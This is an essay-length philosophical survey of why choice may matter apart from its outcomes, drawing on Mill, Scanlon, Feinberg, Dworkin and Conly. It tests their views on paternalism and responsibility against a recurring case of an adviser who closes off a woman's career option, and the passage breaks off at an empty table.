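# The Value of Choice Beyond the Outcomes It Secures

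## What it means to value a choice apart from its result

In moral and political philosophy, the value of choice concerns why it matters that people decide things for themselves, as distinct from whether they end up with good things. Philosophers mostly discuss it in arguments about paternalism (roughly, overriding people for their own good), but it comes up whenever an institution has to settle how much to let the people it serves decide. Bhattacharya (2020), in *When and why might choice in public services have intrinsic (dis)value?*, gives schools, hospitals and social care as examples. Over the past 30 to 40 years, several governments have let users choose more of these services. Supporters have argued that choice makes the services better and, separately, that people ought to have it whatever its effect on the services. Exam results and mortality rates are evidence about the first claim,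 but it is much less obvious what would count as evidence about the second.

Suppose Ana has been offered a secure job in an insurance office. Until Friday, she can instead lease a shop where she could open a bakery, but she cannot do both. Her adviser, an old family friend, knows her well and wants only the best for her. In decisions like this, the adviser picks the option that will go better eight times in ten, and Ana six times in ten. Ana has all the facts the adviser has but weighs them less well. The adviser knows the landlord and could send the lease to someone else with one telephone call. The adviser concludes that the job will go better and makes the call before Ana has decided. What, if anything, has Ana lost?

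Leaving the choice to the adviser raises her chance of getting the better option from 60 to 80 percent, but many people in her place would still mind doing so. In *The Significance of Choice*, the philosopher T. M. Scanlon (1986) wrote that he wanted to choose his own furniture and pictures, and even write his own lectures, although a decorator, an art expert or a talented graduate student might do these things better. He felt this more strongly about what career to follow and how to live.

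### Choices and what gives them value

An option set is the collection of alternatives open to a person, exactly one of which will come about. Ana's option set contains the job and the bakery, and it would have a third member if she could also turn both down. The adviser's call reduces her options to one.

Scanlon pointed out that the word "choice" covers both something a person does and a situation a person faces. A person has a choice when the outcome depends on their response, and makes a choice by responding. People can have a choice without making one. *Responsibility and the Value of Choice* (Scanlon, 2013) gives the example of a gym that is closing down and warns its members to empty their lockers by April 1. Scanlon imagines that he means to fetch his shoes and racquet but forgets. He never decided to give them up, but he had the choice, and that is a large part of why the owners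 may dispose of them. People can also go through the effort of making a choice when they don't have one, as Ana does if she sits up on Thursday night and settles on the bakery, not knowing that the adviser has already rung the landlord. She might therefore miss the activity of deciding, or she might mind that the outcome no longer depended on her. She could mind the latter even if she would have dithered until the offer lapsed.

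Choice can also be valuable in different ways. Something has instrumental value when it helps someone get something else they want. For example, choosing one's own dinner has instrumental value because most diners know what they like. Something has intrinsic value when it is good for its own sake, and happiness is the usual example. Something has constitutive value when it is part of a larger good, as a chorus is part of a song rather than a means of obtaining it.

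A choice valued only for its result can be replaced by anything that secures the same result. If choosing is only a means to a good dinner, a well-informed friend can order for the diner. But if having chosen her work is part of what makes Ana's working life a good one, no adviser can supply that part, however reliable. Philosophers who connect self-government with well-being disagree on this point, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy*. Some count self-government as a part of well-being, and others as something that reliably leads to it.

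Choosing and getting what one chose usually happen together, so Bhattacharya separates their value by holding the result fixed. In one imaginary world, every family chooses its school. In another, an omniscient planner foresees what each family would choose and assigns that school without asking. Children attend the same schools in both worlds, so anything that makes the first world better or worse must come from the choosing. The hours families lose to comparing schools, for example, make it worse. Bhattacharya calls all such effects intrinsic value or disvalue, including the pleasure some parents take in school open days, but acknowledges that philosophers generally use the term differently. In the stricter sense, choosing that is good only because it is fun has instrumental value, since it is good only as a means to pleasure.

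Ana's case is harder than the planner's because the adviser sometimes sends her where she would not have gone. Anyone who thinks choosing is valuable in itself has to show both that it has this value for her and that the value is worth a drop from eight in ten to six in ten.

### Autonomy

Arguments about people like Ana often use the word "autonomy", from the Greek for "self" and "law". In *Autonomy, Sovereignty, and Privacy*, the legal philosopher Joel Feinberg (1983) distinguished four meanings of the word: the capacity to govern oneself, the condition of doing so, an ideal of character drawn from that condition, and a sovereign authority, or right, over oneself like that of an independent state over its territory. For most purposes, distinguishing the capacity, the ideal and the right is enough.

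John Christman, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003), describes autonomy as the capacity to be one's own person and to live by reasons and motives that are one's own rather than the product of manipulation. An adult who can compare two offers and act on the comparison has this capacity, while a small child does not. Accounts of autonomy usually require some competence, such as self-control and rational thought, and some authenticity, meaning that the desires behind the decision really belong to the person. Christman separates a basic level of autonomy, which most adults reach, from an ideal that few or no people reach. A woman who has thought hard about what she cares about and arranged her whole life around it comes close to the ideal. As a right, autonomy is a claim against other people. A timid conformist who has never questioned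 anything may fall far short of the ideal and still have the right to refuse an operation. Feinberg placed the decisions that shape a life at the centre of this right, including what to study, what career to enter, whom to marry and whether to have children.

The adviser's call affects these three things differently. It doesn't change Ana's capacity, since she can think as clearly on Saturday as she could on Thursday. Whether it sets her back from the ideal depends on whether the ideal requires her to have picked her work herself or only requires that the work fit her deepest values. Bhattacharya observes that if the fit is what matters, choice is only a means to it, and a perceptive adviser might achieve it just as well. But if Ana has a right to decide what career to enter, the call infringed that right as soon as the landlord agreed, however she fares afterwards.

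### Paternalism and the unsafe bridge

Gerald Dworkin, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism*, proposes three conditions for calling an act paternalistic: it interferes with another person's liberty or autonomy, it is done without that person's consent, and the only reason for it is a belief that it will improve the person's welfare or otherwise promote their interests, values or good. Ana does not have to protest, or even learn of the call, for her consent to be missing; it is enough that nobody asked her. The adviser would not have acted paternalistically if they had only argued for the job, or if Ana had said "you decide".

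Dworkin finds the interference condition the hardest to pin down. His example is a father who distrusts one child with money and leaves that child's share to a sibling to spend on the child's behalf. The child had no legal claim to the money, so it is hard to say what liberty the father has interfered with. Ana had no claim to the shop either, but she had an offer open until Friday, which makes the adviser's call a clearer case of interference than the father's will.

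Soft paternalists would interfere only when a choice is uninformed or not voluntary, while hard paternalists would sometimes override a choice that is both informed and voluntary. The standard example comes from John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859). A man starts to cross a bridge, and an onlooker who knows it is unsafe has no time to warn him. Mill thought the onlooker could seize the man and turn him back without really infringing his liberty, because liberty means doing what one desires and the man does not desire to fall into the river. In Dworkin's version, the man speaks only Japanese and the onlooker cannot explain the danger. A soft paternalist would hold him just long enough to find out whether he knows about the bridge. If he knows and still wants to cross, even to his death, the soft paternalist would let him go, but a hard paternalist might keep hold of him.

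Mill added a qualification that matters more for Ana than the bridge does. When harm is possible but not certain, he wrote, only the person taking the risk can judge whether the motive is good enough, so others may warn but not restrain them. He made exceptions for children, the delirious and people too excited or absorbed to think. A bakery is this kind of risk, so by Mill's rule the adviser may tell Ana everything that could go wrong but must not use the telephone to stop her.

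How far soft paternalism reaches depends on how much a voluntary choice requires. Begon, in *Recent Work on Paternalism*, lists the defects that count against voluntariness in Feinberg's later work: coercion, ignorance of the relevant facts, a disturbed emotional state, mistaken reasoning and a failure to think the matter over. Few decisions are free of all five, so Feinberg treated voluntariness as a matter of degree. Hanna (2018), in *Hard and Soft Paternalism*, examines his way of drawing the line critically, while counting the distinction itself as crucial to most antipaternalist views. A determined soft paternalist could even say that Ana, who weighs evidence less well than the adviser, is reasoning badly and does not choose voluntarily. That would license interference with almost anyone who knows a better judge. Her case is a test of hard paternalism only if her judgment is of the ordinary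 adult kind, good enough to be hers to use and not as good as an expert's. (The labels also vary. Begon notes that some writers call paternalism soft when it helps people to reach goals of their own, and hard when it imposes goals on them.)

### Worse off and wronged

Whether Ana's life is worse for lacking the choice is a different question from whether the adviser wrongs her by taking it away, though people often confuse the two. Feinberg describes the contrast as one between a person's good and a person's right. Ana can be worse off without anyone being at fault, because this is a comparison between two ways her life might go. She is wronged only if somebody failed to give her something they owed her.

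Suppose the bakery would have failed within a year, and Ana does well in the insurance office. Judged by the outcome, the adviser's decision made her better off. She may still have a complaint, as a patient does against a surgeon who operates successfully without asking. Now suppose there was no adviser, but a burst pipe ruins the shop on Thursday and the landlord has nothing left to let. Ana ends up in the same job on the same pay, again without getting to decide. If having chosen one's work is part of a good life, her life lacks that part in both cases, but in the second nobody has wronged her.

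The answers can also agree. The adviser is mistaken two times in ten, and in one of those cases Ana may lose a bakery that would have succeeded to someone who had no right to interfere, which is both a loss and a wrong. If Ana is instead tired of the question and asks the adviser to decide, and the adviser decides well, it is hard to find either.

The two questions are related. Dworkin notes that someone may consider being respected as an independent agent part of a good life. If Ana does, every wrong of this kind also makes her worse off in one respect, and her salary and health alone can't show whether the call left her better off. She can still be better off on the whole if the gain that came with the loss is larger.

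Whether a gain to a person can also cancel a wrong done to her depends on how her right to choose relates to her good. Feinberg set out four positions on this relation. On the first, she has the right only because, and only as far as, using it serves her good. On the second, using the right always serves her good on balance, so the two never conflict. On the third, the right is basic and holds even against her good. On the fourth, both are basic and must be weighed case by case. Scanlon similarly holds that the demand for institutions to make outcomes depend on people's choices is independent of the demand that they promote people's welfare, and that the two can conflict.

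### Four views of the case

On the instrumental view, choice matters only for what it brings about. On Scanlon's plural account, people have several reasons to want outcomes to depend on their choices, some of which concern what a choice expresses about them or what being refused it implies about their competence. On the intrinsic view, having or making a choice is good in itself. On the authority view, a person has the final say over certain matters in her own life, and others must respect that authority whether or not she uses it well. Feinberg calls this sovereignty.

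The instrumental and intrinsic views concern what makes Ana's life go well, while the authority view concerns what other people may do to her, so someone could hold both the intrinsic view and the authority view. Scanlon addresses both questions, because he begins with what people have reason to want for themselves and works from there to what they may demand of institutions and each other.

The views differ most clearly when the adviser really is the better judge. An instrumentalist who sets side effects aside has to conclude that Ana should welcome the adviser's decision. Scanlon's answer depends largely on how much reason she has to want her work to reflect her own judgment. A defender of the intrinsic view will say that Ana loses something whatever the result, though the loss may be small and outweighed by a good enough result. A defender of the authority view can grant that Ana is better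 off and still hold that the adviser wronged her.

Other versions of the case divide these views differently. If the adviser correctly predicts Ana's decision and acts on the prediction, an instrumentalist again has nothing to regret, while someone who holds the authority view will object that nobody asked her. If a stranger adds a third offer that Ana would never accept, some defenders of the intrinsic view will say she has gained something. And if she wants the secure job only because she grew up in a town where women did not run shops, a defender of the authority view has to decide whether her choice still binds anyone.

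## The view that choice matters only for what it brings about

An instrumentalist can value choice highly. People who decide for themselves often end up with things that suit them, and they get better at deciding. They also don't have to put up with others running their lives. But if the adviser's decision does Ana more good than her own would have, counting all such effects, an instrumentalist thinks she has no loss to regret.

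### Mill on knowledge and practice

Mill opposed nearly all paternalism towards sane adults, but much of his case rests on the results of letting people choose. One argument in *On Liberty* appeals to what people know, and another to what choosing does to them.

Mill makes the argument from knowledge in the fourth chapter. He writes that the most ordinary people have "means of knowledge immeasurably surpassing those that can be possessed by any one else" about their own feelings and circumstances. They also care most about how their own lives go. Society sees them from outside and has to act on general presumptions, which may be false, or true in general but wrong about a particular person. Mill thought the strongest argument against public interference in purely personal conduct was that the public would probably interfere wrongly, and in the wrong place.

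This argument is about who makes fewer mistakes, and Ana's adviser is a hard case for it. Mill says that other people have only a trifling interest in someone's welfare, except in cases of strong personal attachment, and the adviser is an old family friend. Gerald Dworkin (2013), in a review of Sarah Conly's *Against Autonomy*, also points out that Mill never said people are the best judges of their own interests. Ana may know better than anyone that she hates offices and still misjudge how many bakeries survive their first year. Sunstein (2019), in *Back to Mill?*, responds to findings about human error by presuming in favour of people's own choices only if, among other things, the people choosing are adequately informed.

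The argument from practice, in the third chapter, would hold even if the adviser never made a mistake. Mill imagines someone who follows a custom that is good in general and also suits him, but only because it is the custom. That person "gains no practice either in discerning or in desiring what is best". Mental powers, like muscles, improve only with use, and choosing a plan of life uses nearly all of them, from observation to the firmness needed to keep to a decision.

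Mill values practice in choosing for more than the better decisions it leads to later. He grants that other people might guide someone who lacks these qualities along a good path, but asks what that person's "comparative worth as a human being" would be. He thinks it would be a considerable loss to exchange people for automatons, even if the automatons could build our houses and say our prayers. So a developed character is valuable for its own sake, but choosing might still be only a means to it, as lifting weights is a means to a strong back. Suppose Ana could take a pill on Thursday that gave her all the discernment and firmness she would otherwise get from years of hard decisions. An instrumentalist would tell her to take the pill and let the adviser deal with the landlord. Anyone who thinks she would still be missing something must value using those powers as well as having them, and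 so no longer treats choice as only a means.

One sentence in the same chapter seems to go further. Mill writes that if a person has a tolerable amount of common sense and experience, his own way of arranging his life is the best, not because of its merit but because "it is his own mode". Taken literally, this means that a way of life is better for being one's own, whatever else is true of it. But Mill immediately compares lives to clothes, and the comparison is about fit. A man can't get a coat or boots that fit unless they are made to his measurements or he has a whole warehouse to choose from, and Mill asks whether it is any easier to fit him with a life. According to The Victorian Web, Mill did not love variety as such but believed that people differ and would live differently if others let them. On this reading, an adviser who knows Ana well enough could choose for her, just as a tailor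 with her measurements could make her a coat. The condition about common sense supports this reading, since a way of life chosen without common sense is just as much one's own.

Dworkin prefers to read Mill as treating liberty as a constitutive part of a good life. Mill's text also supports this reading, including his complaint that hardly anyone sees "any intrinsic worth" in individual spontaneity. Mill probably valued liberty both as part of a good life and for its results. But his arguments about results do not depend on the constitutive claim, so an instrumentalist can accept them and reject that claim.

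### The best-member rule

Economists have a compact way of stating the instrumental view. If S is an option set and u(x) is how good option x is by the person's own preferences, then the value of the set is

V(S) = max u(x), taken over every x in S.

On this view, a set of options is worth as much as its best member. Ferreira, Hanaki and colleagues (2025), in *Freedom counts*, call this standard practice in economics, where it is called indirect utility. They illustrate the problem with two menus, one offering an apple and an orange and the other only an apple. The rule gives both menus the same value for someone who likes apples at least as much as oranges.

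On this view, removing an option nobody would use takes away nothing of value. A planner could remove every option but the best without changing the value of the set. If the job is better for Ana, the adviser took nothing of value from her by closing off the bakery.

The view is less harsh than it sounds, because an option can be useful without being used. If Ana might want the shop in case she is miserable at the insurance office, an instrumentalist will see value in keeping the lease available. Only options she would not take in any circumstances are worthless to an instrumentalist.

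The rule also assumes that people pick the best thing available to them. Ana often doesn't.

### Ana's choice in numbers

Suppose a good result is worth 100 to Ana and a bad one 40. Suppose too that she has spent the week talking to bakers, which has raised her chance of picking the better option from 60 percent to 65. The adviser's chance is still 80 percent. The expected values are:

Ana chooses: 0.65 × 100 + 0.35 × 40 = 79

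The adviser chooses: 0.80 × 100 + 0.20 × 40 = 88

By the best-member rule, Ana's option set is worth 100. Her mistakes would lose her 21 of that on average, and the adviser's would lose her 12. Anyone who appeals to the value of choosing as such to justify leaving the choice with Ana therefore has to put that value above 9, which is 15 percent of the difference between a career that works out and one that doesn't.

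The threshold depends on the stakes. If the same two people were choosing between dinners worth 10 and 4, the adviser's advantage would be only 0.9. A fixed bonus for choosing, say 5, would outweigh the adviser's advantage when Ana chooses a dinner but not when she chooses a career. People who value choosing for itself generally want the opposite, so they must hold that its value grows with the importance of the decision.

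An instrumentalist can also look for the missing 9 among the side effects. Ana may resent the adviser's decision enough to make up the difference, but only if she finds out about it, so secrecy would count in the adviser's favour. Deciding for herself may also be useful practice. Suppose that deciding about the bakery would make her one percentage point more reliable in every later decision of the same size. Each such decision would then go better by 0.6 on average, so she would need fifteen of them to make up the 9. Few people face fifteen decisions as large as a change of career. She would also have to make them without the adviser, because if the adviser were always available, her improvement would not lead to better results until she passed 80 percent.

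A better instrumental defence of Ana's choice starts from the fact that we don't know advisers' success rates in advance. Many people are sure they know what is good for someone else. If half of them are right 80 percent of the time and the other half 50 percent, then letting them all decide gives an average of 65 percent, which is no better than letting Ana decide, and it also causes resentment. A general rule of leaving such decisions to the person concerned could then produce the best results overall, even though it produces worse ones in Ana's case. Much of what Mill says about society's clumsiness supports such a rule.

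### Conly's case for coercion

The rule is only as good as people's choices, and Conly argues in *Against Autonomy* (2013) that these are often bad in ways that more care and introspection will not fix. She begins with someone about to drink anti-freeze because he thinks it is a sports drink. Conly would warn him, and if he didn't believe her, she would pull his arm away. She thinks it would be gratuitously cruel to let him drink out of respect for his decision. She argues that many familiar situations are essentially the same, because people do themselves grave harm only because of an error in thinking.

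Telling people the facts is often not enough. Smokers have heard the warnings and most of them probably wish they didn't smoke, but about 20 percent of American adults were smoking when Conly wrote. She would therefore have the state ban cigarettes and trans-fats, make restaurants serve smaller portions, raise required savings and control how much debt people take on. She wants these measures to help people reach their own ultimate goals, which she thinks they are bad at reaching unaided. She doubts that a soft paternalist can limit interference to uninformed choices, because being informed is a matter of degree. A motorcyclist without a helmet may know the risk and still not really appreciate it. The only limit she accepts is that the benefits of interfering must outweigh the drawbacks, and she counts the feelings of the people coerced as a major drawback.

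Conly also answers Mill's point about practice. She argues that people left to themselves drift into conformity and bad habits, and that they get better at making good decisions by making them, even under guidance. That may be true of a pupil with a teacher, but it is harder to see how being unable to buy cigarettes gives anyone practice in making decisions.

Dworkin compares her position to that of James Fitzjames Stephen, a Victorian critic of Mill. Stephen thought compulsion was bad if its aim was bad, if it would not achieve a good aim, or if it would achieve one at too great a sacrifice. *John Stuart Mill*, an essay on Libertarianism.org, notes that Stephen was himself a utilitarian. He thought Mill was not justified in drawing liberal conclusions from utility.

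Dworkin's main reply is that Conly considers only one response to a value, which is to promote it, or bring about as much of it as possible. People can also honour a value by acting in keeping with it, even when a breach would produce more of it. Conly says that if liberty is part of happiness, the best way to promote it may sometimes be to curtail it. Dworkin answers that her own examples do not fit this description, since a ban on sugary drinks promotes health or long life rather than liberty. If the state could restrict a person's liberty only to give that person more liberty, it could justify far fewer restrictions than Conly wants.

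He also lists people who put something else above their health, such as Jehovah's Witnesses who refuse blood transfusions and cancer patients who refuse chemotherapy to preserve their fertility. These cases damage Conly's view less than they seem to, because she measures success by people's own goals, and a patient who wants children more than a longer life may be pursuing her goals well. A harder case for Conly is a competent patient who refuses treatment and is wrong about what will serve her ends. In medicine she still has the right to refuse, and Dworkin doubts that a consequentialist can justify that right. An instrumentalist could try the defence from unreliable advisers, since doctors also misjudge what their patients want. But that defence weakens as doctors improve, and most people who believe in the patient's right do not think it depends on how often doctors are wrong.

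Some coercion may be justified even if autonomy matters more than Conly allows. Birks (2018), in *How wrong is Paternalism?*, finds value in holding people responsible for their choices, but argues that this value does not always outweigh concerns about their well-being.

### A rule of thumb mistaken for a value

An instrumentalist still has to explain why so many people would mind the adviser's call even after seeing the numbers. The usual explanation is a debunking argument, which explains a belief in a way that removes the reason to trust it. Choosing for oneself usually gets good results, so people come to want it. They keep wanting it even when choosing does no good, and they mistake this desire for a perception that choice has some further value.

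Both steps have some support. *Choice, control, and animal welfare* describes a proposal by Leotti and colleagues that a need for choice evolved because control over the environment helps an animal to survive. The psychologist Baron (1994), in *Nonconsequentialist decisions*, offers a mechanism that could explain why the want persists. He suggests that people learn a rule that works in some cases, lose sight of its purpose and apply it too widely, like pupils who learn that base times height gives the area of a parallelogram and then use it on other shapes. In one of the studies he reports, 39 percent of subjects would vote for a 100 percent tax on gasoline. Of those who would vote against it, 48 percent thought it would do more good than harm. Among the opponents who thought this, 35 percent gave as one reason for opposing the tax that it took away a choice people should be able to make.

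Baron counts these votes as errors because he judges decisions by how well they achieve people's goals. But he allows that a goal counts if people really have it apart from their moral rules. If some of his subjects wanted to decide for themselves how much to drive, and did not merely feel bound by a rule about it, the loss of that choice was one of the tax's bad consequences.

Cases where choosing cannot improve the outcome should help test this view. Munuera, Ribes Agost and colleagues (2023), in *Intrinsic motivation for choice varies with individual risk attitudes*, let people either pick between two images on a screen or take one that a computer had picked. The best image on offer was equally likely to pay either way, and people took the choice in 64 percent of trials. They did so even when the computer's image was certain to pay and they could lose only by picking the wrong one themselves.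 In a second experiment, people became indifferent, on average, when the computer's image paid 88 percent of the time and their own best image paid 75 percent of the time. They were willing to give up about 13 percentage points to keep the choice, close to the 15 that separate Ana from her adviser, though the stakes were much smaller.

The pattern also appears when people judge on behalf of others. Ferreira and colleagues asked 4,902 people in ten countries to compare menus of hospitals for two identical patients. At least once, more than 80 percent rated the menu with more freedom as better overall even though they judged its best hospital to be no better than the other menu's. This happened in 48 percent of the comparisons where it was possible.

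These results count against the best-member rule as a description of what people value. They are much weaker evidence against the debunking argument, which predicts that people will keep the habit of preferring choice even where it no longer serves its purpose. Munuera and colleagues could explain their subjects' behaviour only by supposing that people overvalue rewards they get through choice. They also note that rats, pigeons and monkeys prefer choice, and these animals are unlikely to do so because of a considered view about self-government.

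Even if people came to value choice because it was useful, it may also matter for other reasons. Pain presumably evolved because it keeps animals away from injury, but nobody concludes that pain is bad only when it fails to do so. A debunker needs a further reason to think that the wish to choose is different. One possible reason is that people who want to choose even when it won't improve the outcome are making the same mistake as Baron's pupils, who use base times height on a trapezoid. But a pupil who learns why the formula works will stop using it there, whereas Scanlon already knew that a decorator might do his rooms better and still wanted to choose the furniture himself. To show that he is making the pupils' mistake, a debunker would have to show that he has no other reason for wanting to choose.

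## Scanlon's three reasons for wanting a choice

Scanlon observes that it is often good for people to have what happens depend on how they respond when they see the alternatives under the right conditions, and he gives three reasons why. The first, which instrumentalists share, is that choosing helps people get what they want. The second is that some outcomes mean more when they come from a person's own taste or judgment. The third is that where most people decide something for themselves, someone who isn't allowed to looks less than competent. Scanlon does not claim that this list is complete, or that a choice can be valuable in only one of these ways.

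Scanlon has kept the same list since 1986, but he has renamed one of the reasons without changing the idea. He first called it the "demonstrative" value of choice. It became "representative" value in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), where he sets out his moral theory in full, "representational" value in the 2013 restatement that he reprinted in *Morality and Responsibility* (2025), and "expressive" value by 2019.

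### The menu, the present and the clothes

At a restaurant, Scanlon wants to be served what he will feel like eating when the food arrives. His order usually predicts that well, so in 1986 he called this value of choice "predictive" as well as "instrumental".

His choice is a worse predictor if he is drunk or wants to impress his companions with his French, and it is close to useless if the menu is in Chinese, which he can't read. Its value also depends on who else might order, since friends who know the cuisine may do better. The instrumental value of Ana's choice also depends on the alternative. In the earlier calculation, deciding for herself was worth 79 on average. Tossing a coin would be worth 70, so her choice has an instrumental value of 9 compared with a coin. The adviser's decision is worth 88, so her choice has an instrumental value of minus 9 compared with the adviser.

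Scanlon wants to choose his wife's anniversary present himself. If he only wanted her to like it, he would do better to let her choose. But a present he picks reflects what he remembers about her tastes, how much time he was willing to spend and perhaps some imagination. This is the representative value of choice, and it is also why he wants to furnish his own flat.

Scanlon's having chosen the present is part of what makes it valuable, so the value of his choice is constitutive. An instrumentalist might reply that a present with a special meaning is just another result, which Scanlon gets by choosing. But nobody else could get that result for him. If a shop assistant correctly guessed what he would choose and sent the same scarf, his wife would have the scarf, but it would not reflect his thought about her.

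Representative value can also explain why choosing a career should count for more than choosing a dinner. A fixed bonus for choosing could not explain this difference. Scanlon (2019), in *Health Care and Responsibility*, notes that reasons of this kind depend on the subject matter. A career takes up much of a person's life and reflects more of her than a dinner does, so Ana can reasonably care more about having chosen it. Scanlon doesn't put numbers on these reasons, so we can't use his account to determine whether they are worth more than 9 to her.

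His later example of symbolic value is a teenager whose mother insists on choosing the teenager's clothes. The mother may have excellent taste, and may even pick the same jacket her child would have picked, but her insistence is still humiliating because other teenagers choose their own clothes and it implies that her child can't. Adults have similar reasons. Scanlon might enjoy his dinner more if his friends ordered it, which gives him an instrumental reason to let them. But he might still order for himself for a symbolic reason, to avoid showing how little he knows about food, wine and foreign cultures.

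Ana has a representative reason to object to the adviser's call, because her work will now reflect the adviser's judgment instead of hers. She also has a symbolic reason, because the landlord has learned that somebody else makes such decisions for her.

### Choices people would rather not have

All three kinds of value can be negative. A person who chooses badly when drunk has an instrumental reason not to have certain choices late at night. Scanlon's example for representative value is the mother in *Sophie's Choice*, whom a concentration camp guard forces to choose which of her two children will live. Scanlon thinks it would have been better for her if the guard had picked. One child would still have died, but nobody could have taken the result to show that she loved the other more. In a milder case, Scanlon's friend and a stranger are candidates for the same job. He might prefer someone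 else to decide, so that the outcome need not reflect how he weighs merit against loyalty.

Scanlon gives no example of negative symbolic value, but one is easy to imagine. If a firm's secretary books hotels for the other partners, a new partner who has to choose her own may suspect that they do not regard her as an equal.

On Scanlon's account, a choice is worth having only when there is some reason to want the outcome to depend on it, so he can say that Sophie had no reason at all to want hers. Her case is awkward for anyone who thinks that having a choice is always good to some degree, because they have to say that the guard gave her something of value along with the horror.

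### Whose valuation counts

People can value the same choice very differently. Scanlon mentions drivers who regard the threat of a fine for not wearing a seat belt, or even a short warning buzzer, as a significant loss. He thinks the loss is trivial and would rather have the choice with the buzzer than without it.

He therefore distinguishes two measures of a choice's value. Its "fully individualized" value is its value to one particular person. This depends on how much she cares about having the alternatives, which one comes about, and being the one who decides, and also on how well she will choose. It is the value she *should* give the choice in advance, based on her own values and tendencies, so she can be wrong about it. If Ana believes she is right nine times in ten, she overestimates the fully individualized value of deciding.

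The "normalized" value of a choice is a rough standard value for choices of its type. We use normalized values to argue about moral principles and institutions, because these apply to many people whose individual valuations we don't know. For example, we consider it very important for people to choose what they wear and whom they live with, and much less important for them to choose what other people wear or eat. Not everyone agrees, but Scanlon thinks such values are a fair place to start when people have to justify a rule to each other. They also assume that people have ordinary foresight and self-control.

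The difference matters for Ana because her adviser knows her. The adviser could say that choosing is worth less to her than to most people because she is worse at weighing evidence. Scanlon would answer that the adviser needs a principle that permits the call, and that any such principle would also apply to other advisers and other people's careers. This resembles the instrumentalist's defence, which appeals to the unreliability of advisers, but Scanlon can also count people's representative and symbolic reasons for wanting to choose their work, which would remain even if every adviser were reliable.

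### When a paternalist law seems justified

Scanlon thinks a law that restricts people for their own good is likely to seem justified when four conditions hold:

1. People who make a certain choice are likely to suffer a very serious loss.
2. The circumstances seriously weaken people's ability to protect themselves from that loss by choosing.
3. Taking the choice away costs them very little representative value.
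4. The tendency to choose wrongly is widespread, so the argument for the law doesn't treat any particular group as inferior.

Conly's proposed ban on cigarettes meets this standard quite well. The loss from smoking is serious, and addiction makes choosing a poor protection against it. Smokers who would rather not smoke would lose little representative value, though others may see smoking as part of how they want to live and would lose more. The adviser's call meets the standard badly. A failed bakery is a setback but perhaps not a very serious loss, and Ana's choices are still better than a coin toss. The call also singles her out, and it concerns her career, which is the kind of thing people most want to choose for themselves.

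Scanlon says paternalist laws cause bitterness when people disagree about how serious the loss is or how foolish the choice is. People who would make the choice may think they only have different values from the majority, so the law seems to brand them as incompetent. He doesn't think this resentment has to extend to laws on wages and working hours, which people sometimes also call paternalistic.

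In 2019 Scanlon asked whether disagreement is a reason against paternalism in addition to representative and symbolic reasons. He raised the question again about "libertarian paternalism", Cass Sunstein and Richard Thaler's proposal to steer people towards better options without removing any, for example in retirement saving. Scanlon points out that unseen influences are always present, so it is not obvious why anyone should object to a helpful one. He finds cases less clear when there is no definitely correct answer and people strongly disagree. Chau (2024), in *Commentary on "Responsibility for Health and the Value of Choice"*, discusses whether disagreement affects the justification of such policies at all.

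### From a reason to a claim

Having a reason to want something doesn't entitle a person to it. Scanlon connects reasons to entitlements through contractualism, his general theory of morality. On this theory, an act is right if it is required or allowed by principles that nobody could reasonably reject, assuming that everyone is looking for principles that others could accept too.

Suppose a principle allowed well-informed friends to close off a person's job offers whenever they judged this better for her. People in general have strong reasons to want their work to depend on their own choices, and the principle would deny them this. Their friends could easily leave the choice to them, though they would have to watch some of them make mistakes. So people could reasonably reject the principle, and Ana has a complaint against the adviser. Scanlon thinks people could also reject a principle that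 held them to choices they made under terrible conditions, if others could have improved those conditions without great sacrifice.

Scanlon gives the example of a society without much inequality that needs some people to work overtime at a particular job, so it offers a bonus large enough to attract volunteers. Some people end up with more money and others with more leisure. Because they could choose, this result is much easier to justify than conscripting the same workers would be. In an unregulated market, someone who grew up in very bad conditions may also fail to take a chance to earn more, but Scanlon thinks it may not be enough to reply that the person had the chance. People make their own choices in both cases, but only the overtime scheme guarantees that they choose from a reasonably good position.

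A critic could object that this makes choice one good among others, which a government could trade for efficiency or security. Scanlon replies that people may reasonably give special priority to choosing certain things. He also suggests that choice seems more special than it is because it usually comes last. Once conditions are fair and there are enough safeguards, what a person picks can settle whether she has a complaint, and people easily forget how much the conditions contributed.

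### Digging up the waste

People don't always want the alternatives they have to choose from. Scanlon imagines town officials who must move hazardous waste before it gets into the water supply. They fence off the site, wet the waste down, use covered trucks and warn everyone to stay indoors. Some dust escapes anyway and damages the lungs of two people who are unusually sensitive to it. One is a man who never hears the warnings and goes for his usual walk. The other is a woman who hears them, gets curious and climbs the fence to watch.

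Many people will feel that the woman, unlike the man, has given up her right to complain. Scanlon calls this idea the Forfeiture View, which holds that someone who knowingly passes up a safe option can't complain about the result, even if the choice wasn't foolish. He imagines a third person, an old woman with an outdoor project she cares about greatly. She decides the project is worth more to her than avoiding the risk, and she may be right. On the Forfeiture View, she has no more of a complaint than the woman who climbed the fence.

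Scanlon rejects this view, although he agrees that the woman at the fence has no complaint. In his view, what matters is the position the officials put her in. The fences, the guards and a clear warning gave her as much protection as she could reasonably ask for. The man lacked something anybody would want, because his safety did not depend on a choice he knew he had. The officials may have done all they reasonably could for him, but he was still worse off than she was.

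Scanlon tests this with a man who hears the warning, forgets it, and is exercising in his yard when the trucks go by. Like the gym member who forgets his locker, this man never decides to take a risk. Scanlon thinks the man still can't complain, which suggests that *having* the choice matters more than making it.

One contractualist argument for forfeiture is that it seems unreasonable for a person to reject a principle because of a harm she could easily have avoided. Scanlon answers that people know in advance that they will sometimes choose badly, even when they can see they are doing so. They can therefore reasonably ask for some protection against their own mistakes, and a policy that offers only a warning may not be good enough.

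The same reasoning applies to health care. Scanlon thinks it is harsh but not implausible to let risky behaviour affect whether someone qualifies for state-funded treatment. But if people lost their claim to treatment for every injury they could have avoided, pedestrians would lose it along with motorcyclists, since nobody has to walk near traffic. He would instead ask which activities people should be able to take part in without losing their claim, and the answer depends on how strong their reasons for taking part are. When kidneys are scarce, announcing that certain behaviour lowers a patient's priority for a transplant could reduce the number of people who need one. It would also give people some control over their chances, which a lottery would not.

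Scanlon's argument here is about "substantive" responsibility, which concerns what people can claim from each other, not who deserves to suffer. He separates it from the kind of responsibility that makes blame appropriate. We can call the woman at the fence reckless without thinking it good that her lungs are damaged. Scanlon believes it is never good in itself that someone suffers a loss.

### Voorhoeve's three policies

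In *Scanlon on Substantive Responsibility* (2007), Voorhoeve changed the example so that the officials have to decide which of the two people to protect. They know from experience what will happen under each policy, but not who the two people will be.

| Policy | The man on his walk | The curious woman |
|---|---|---|
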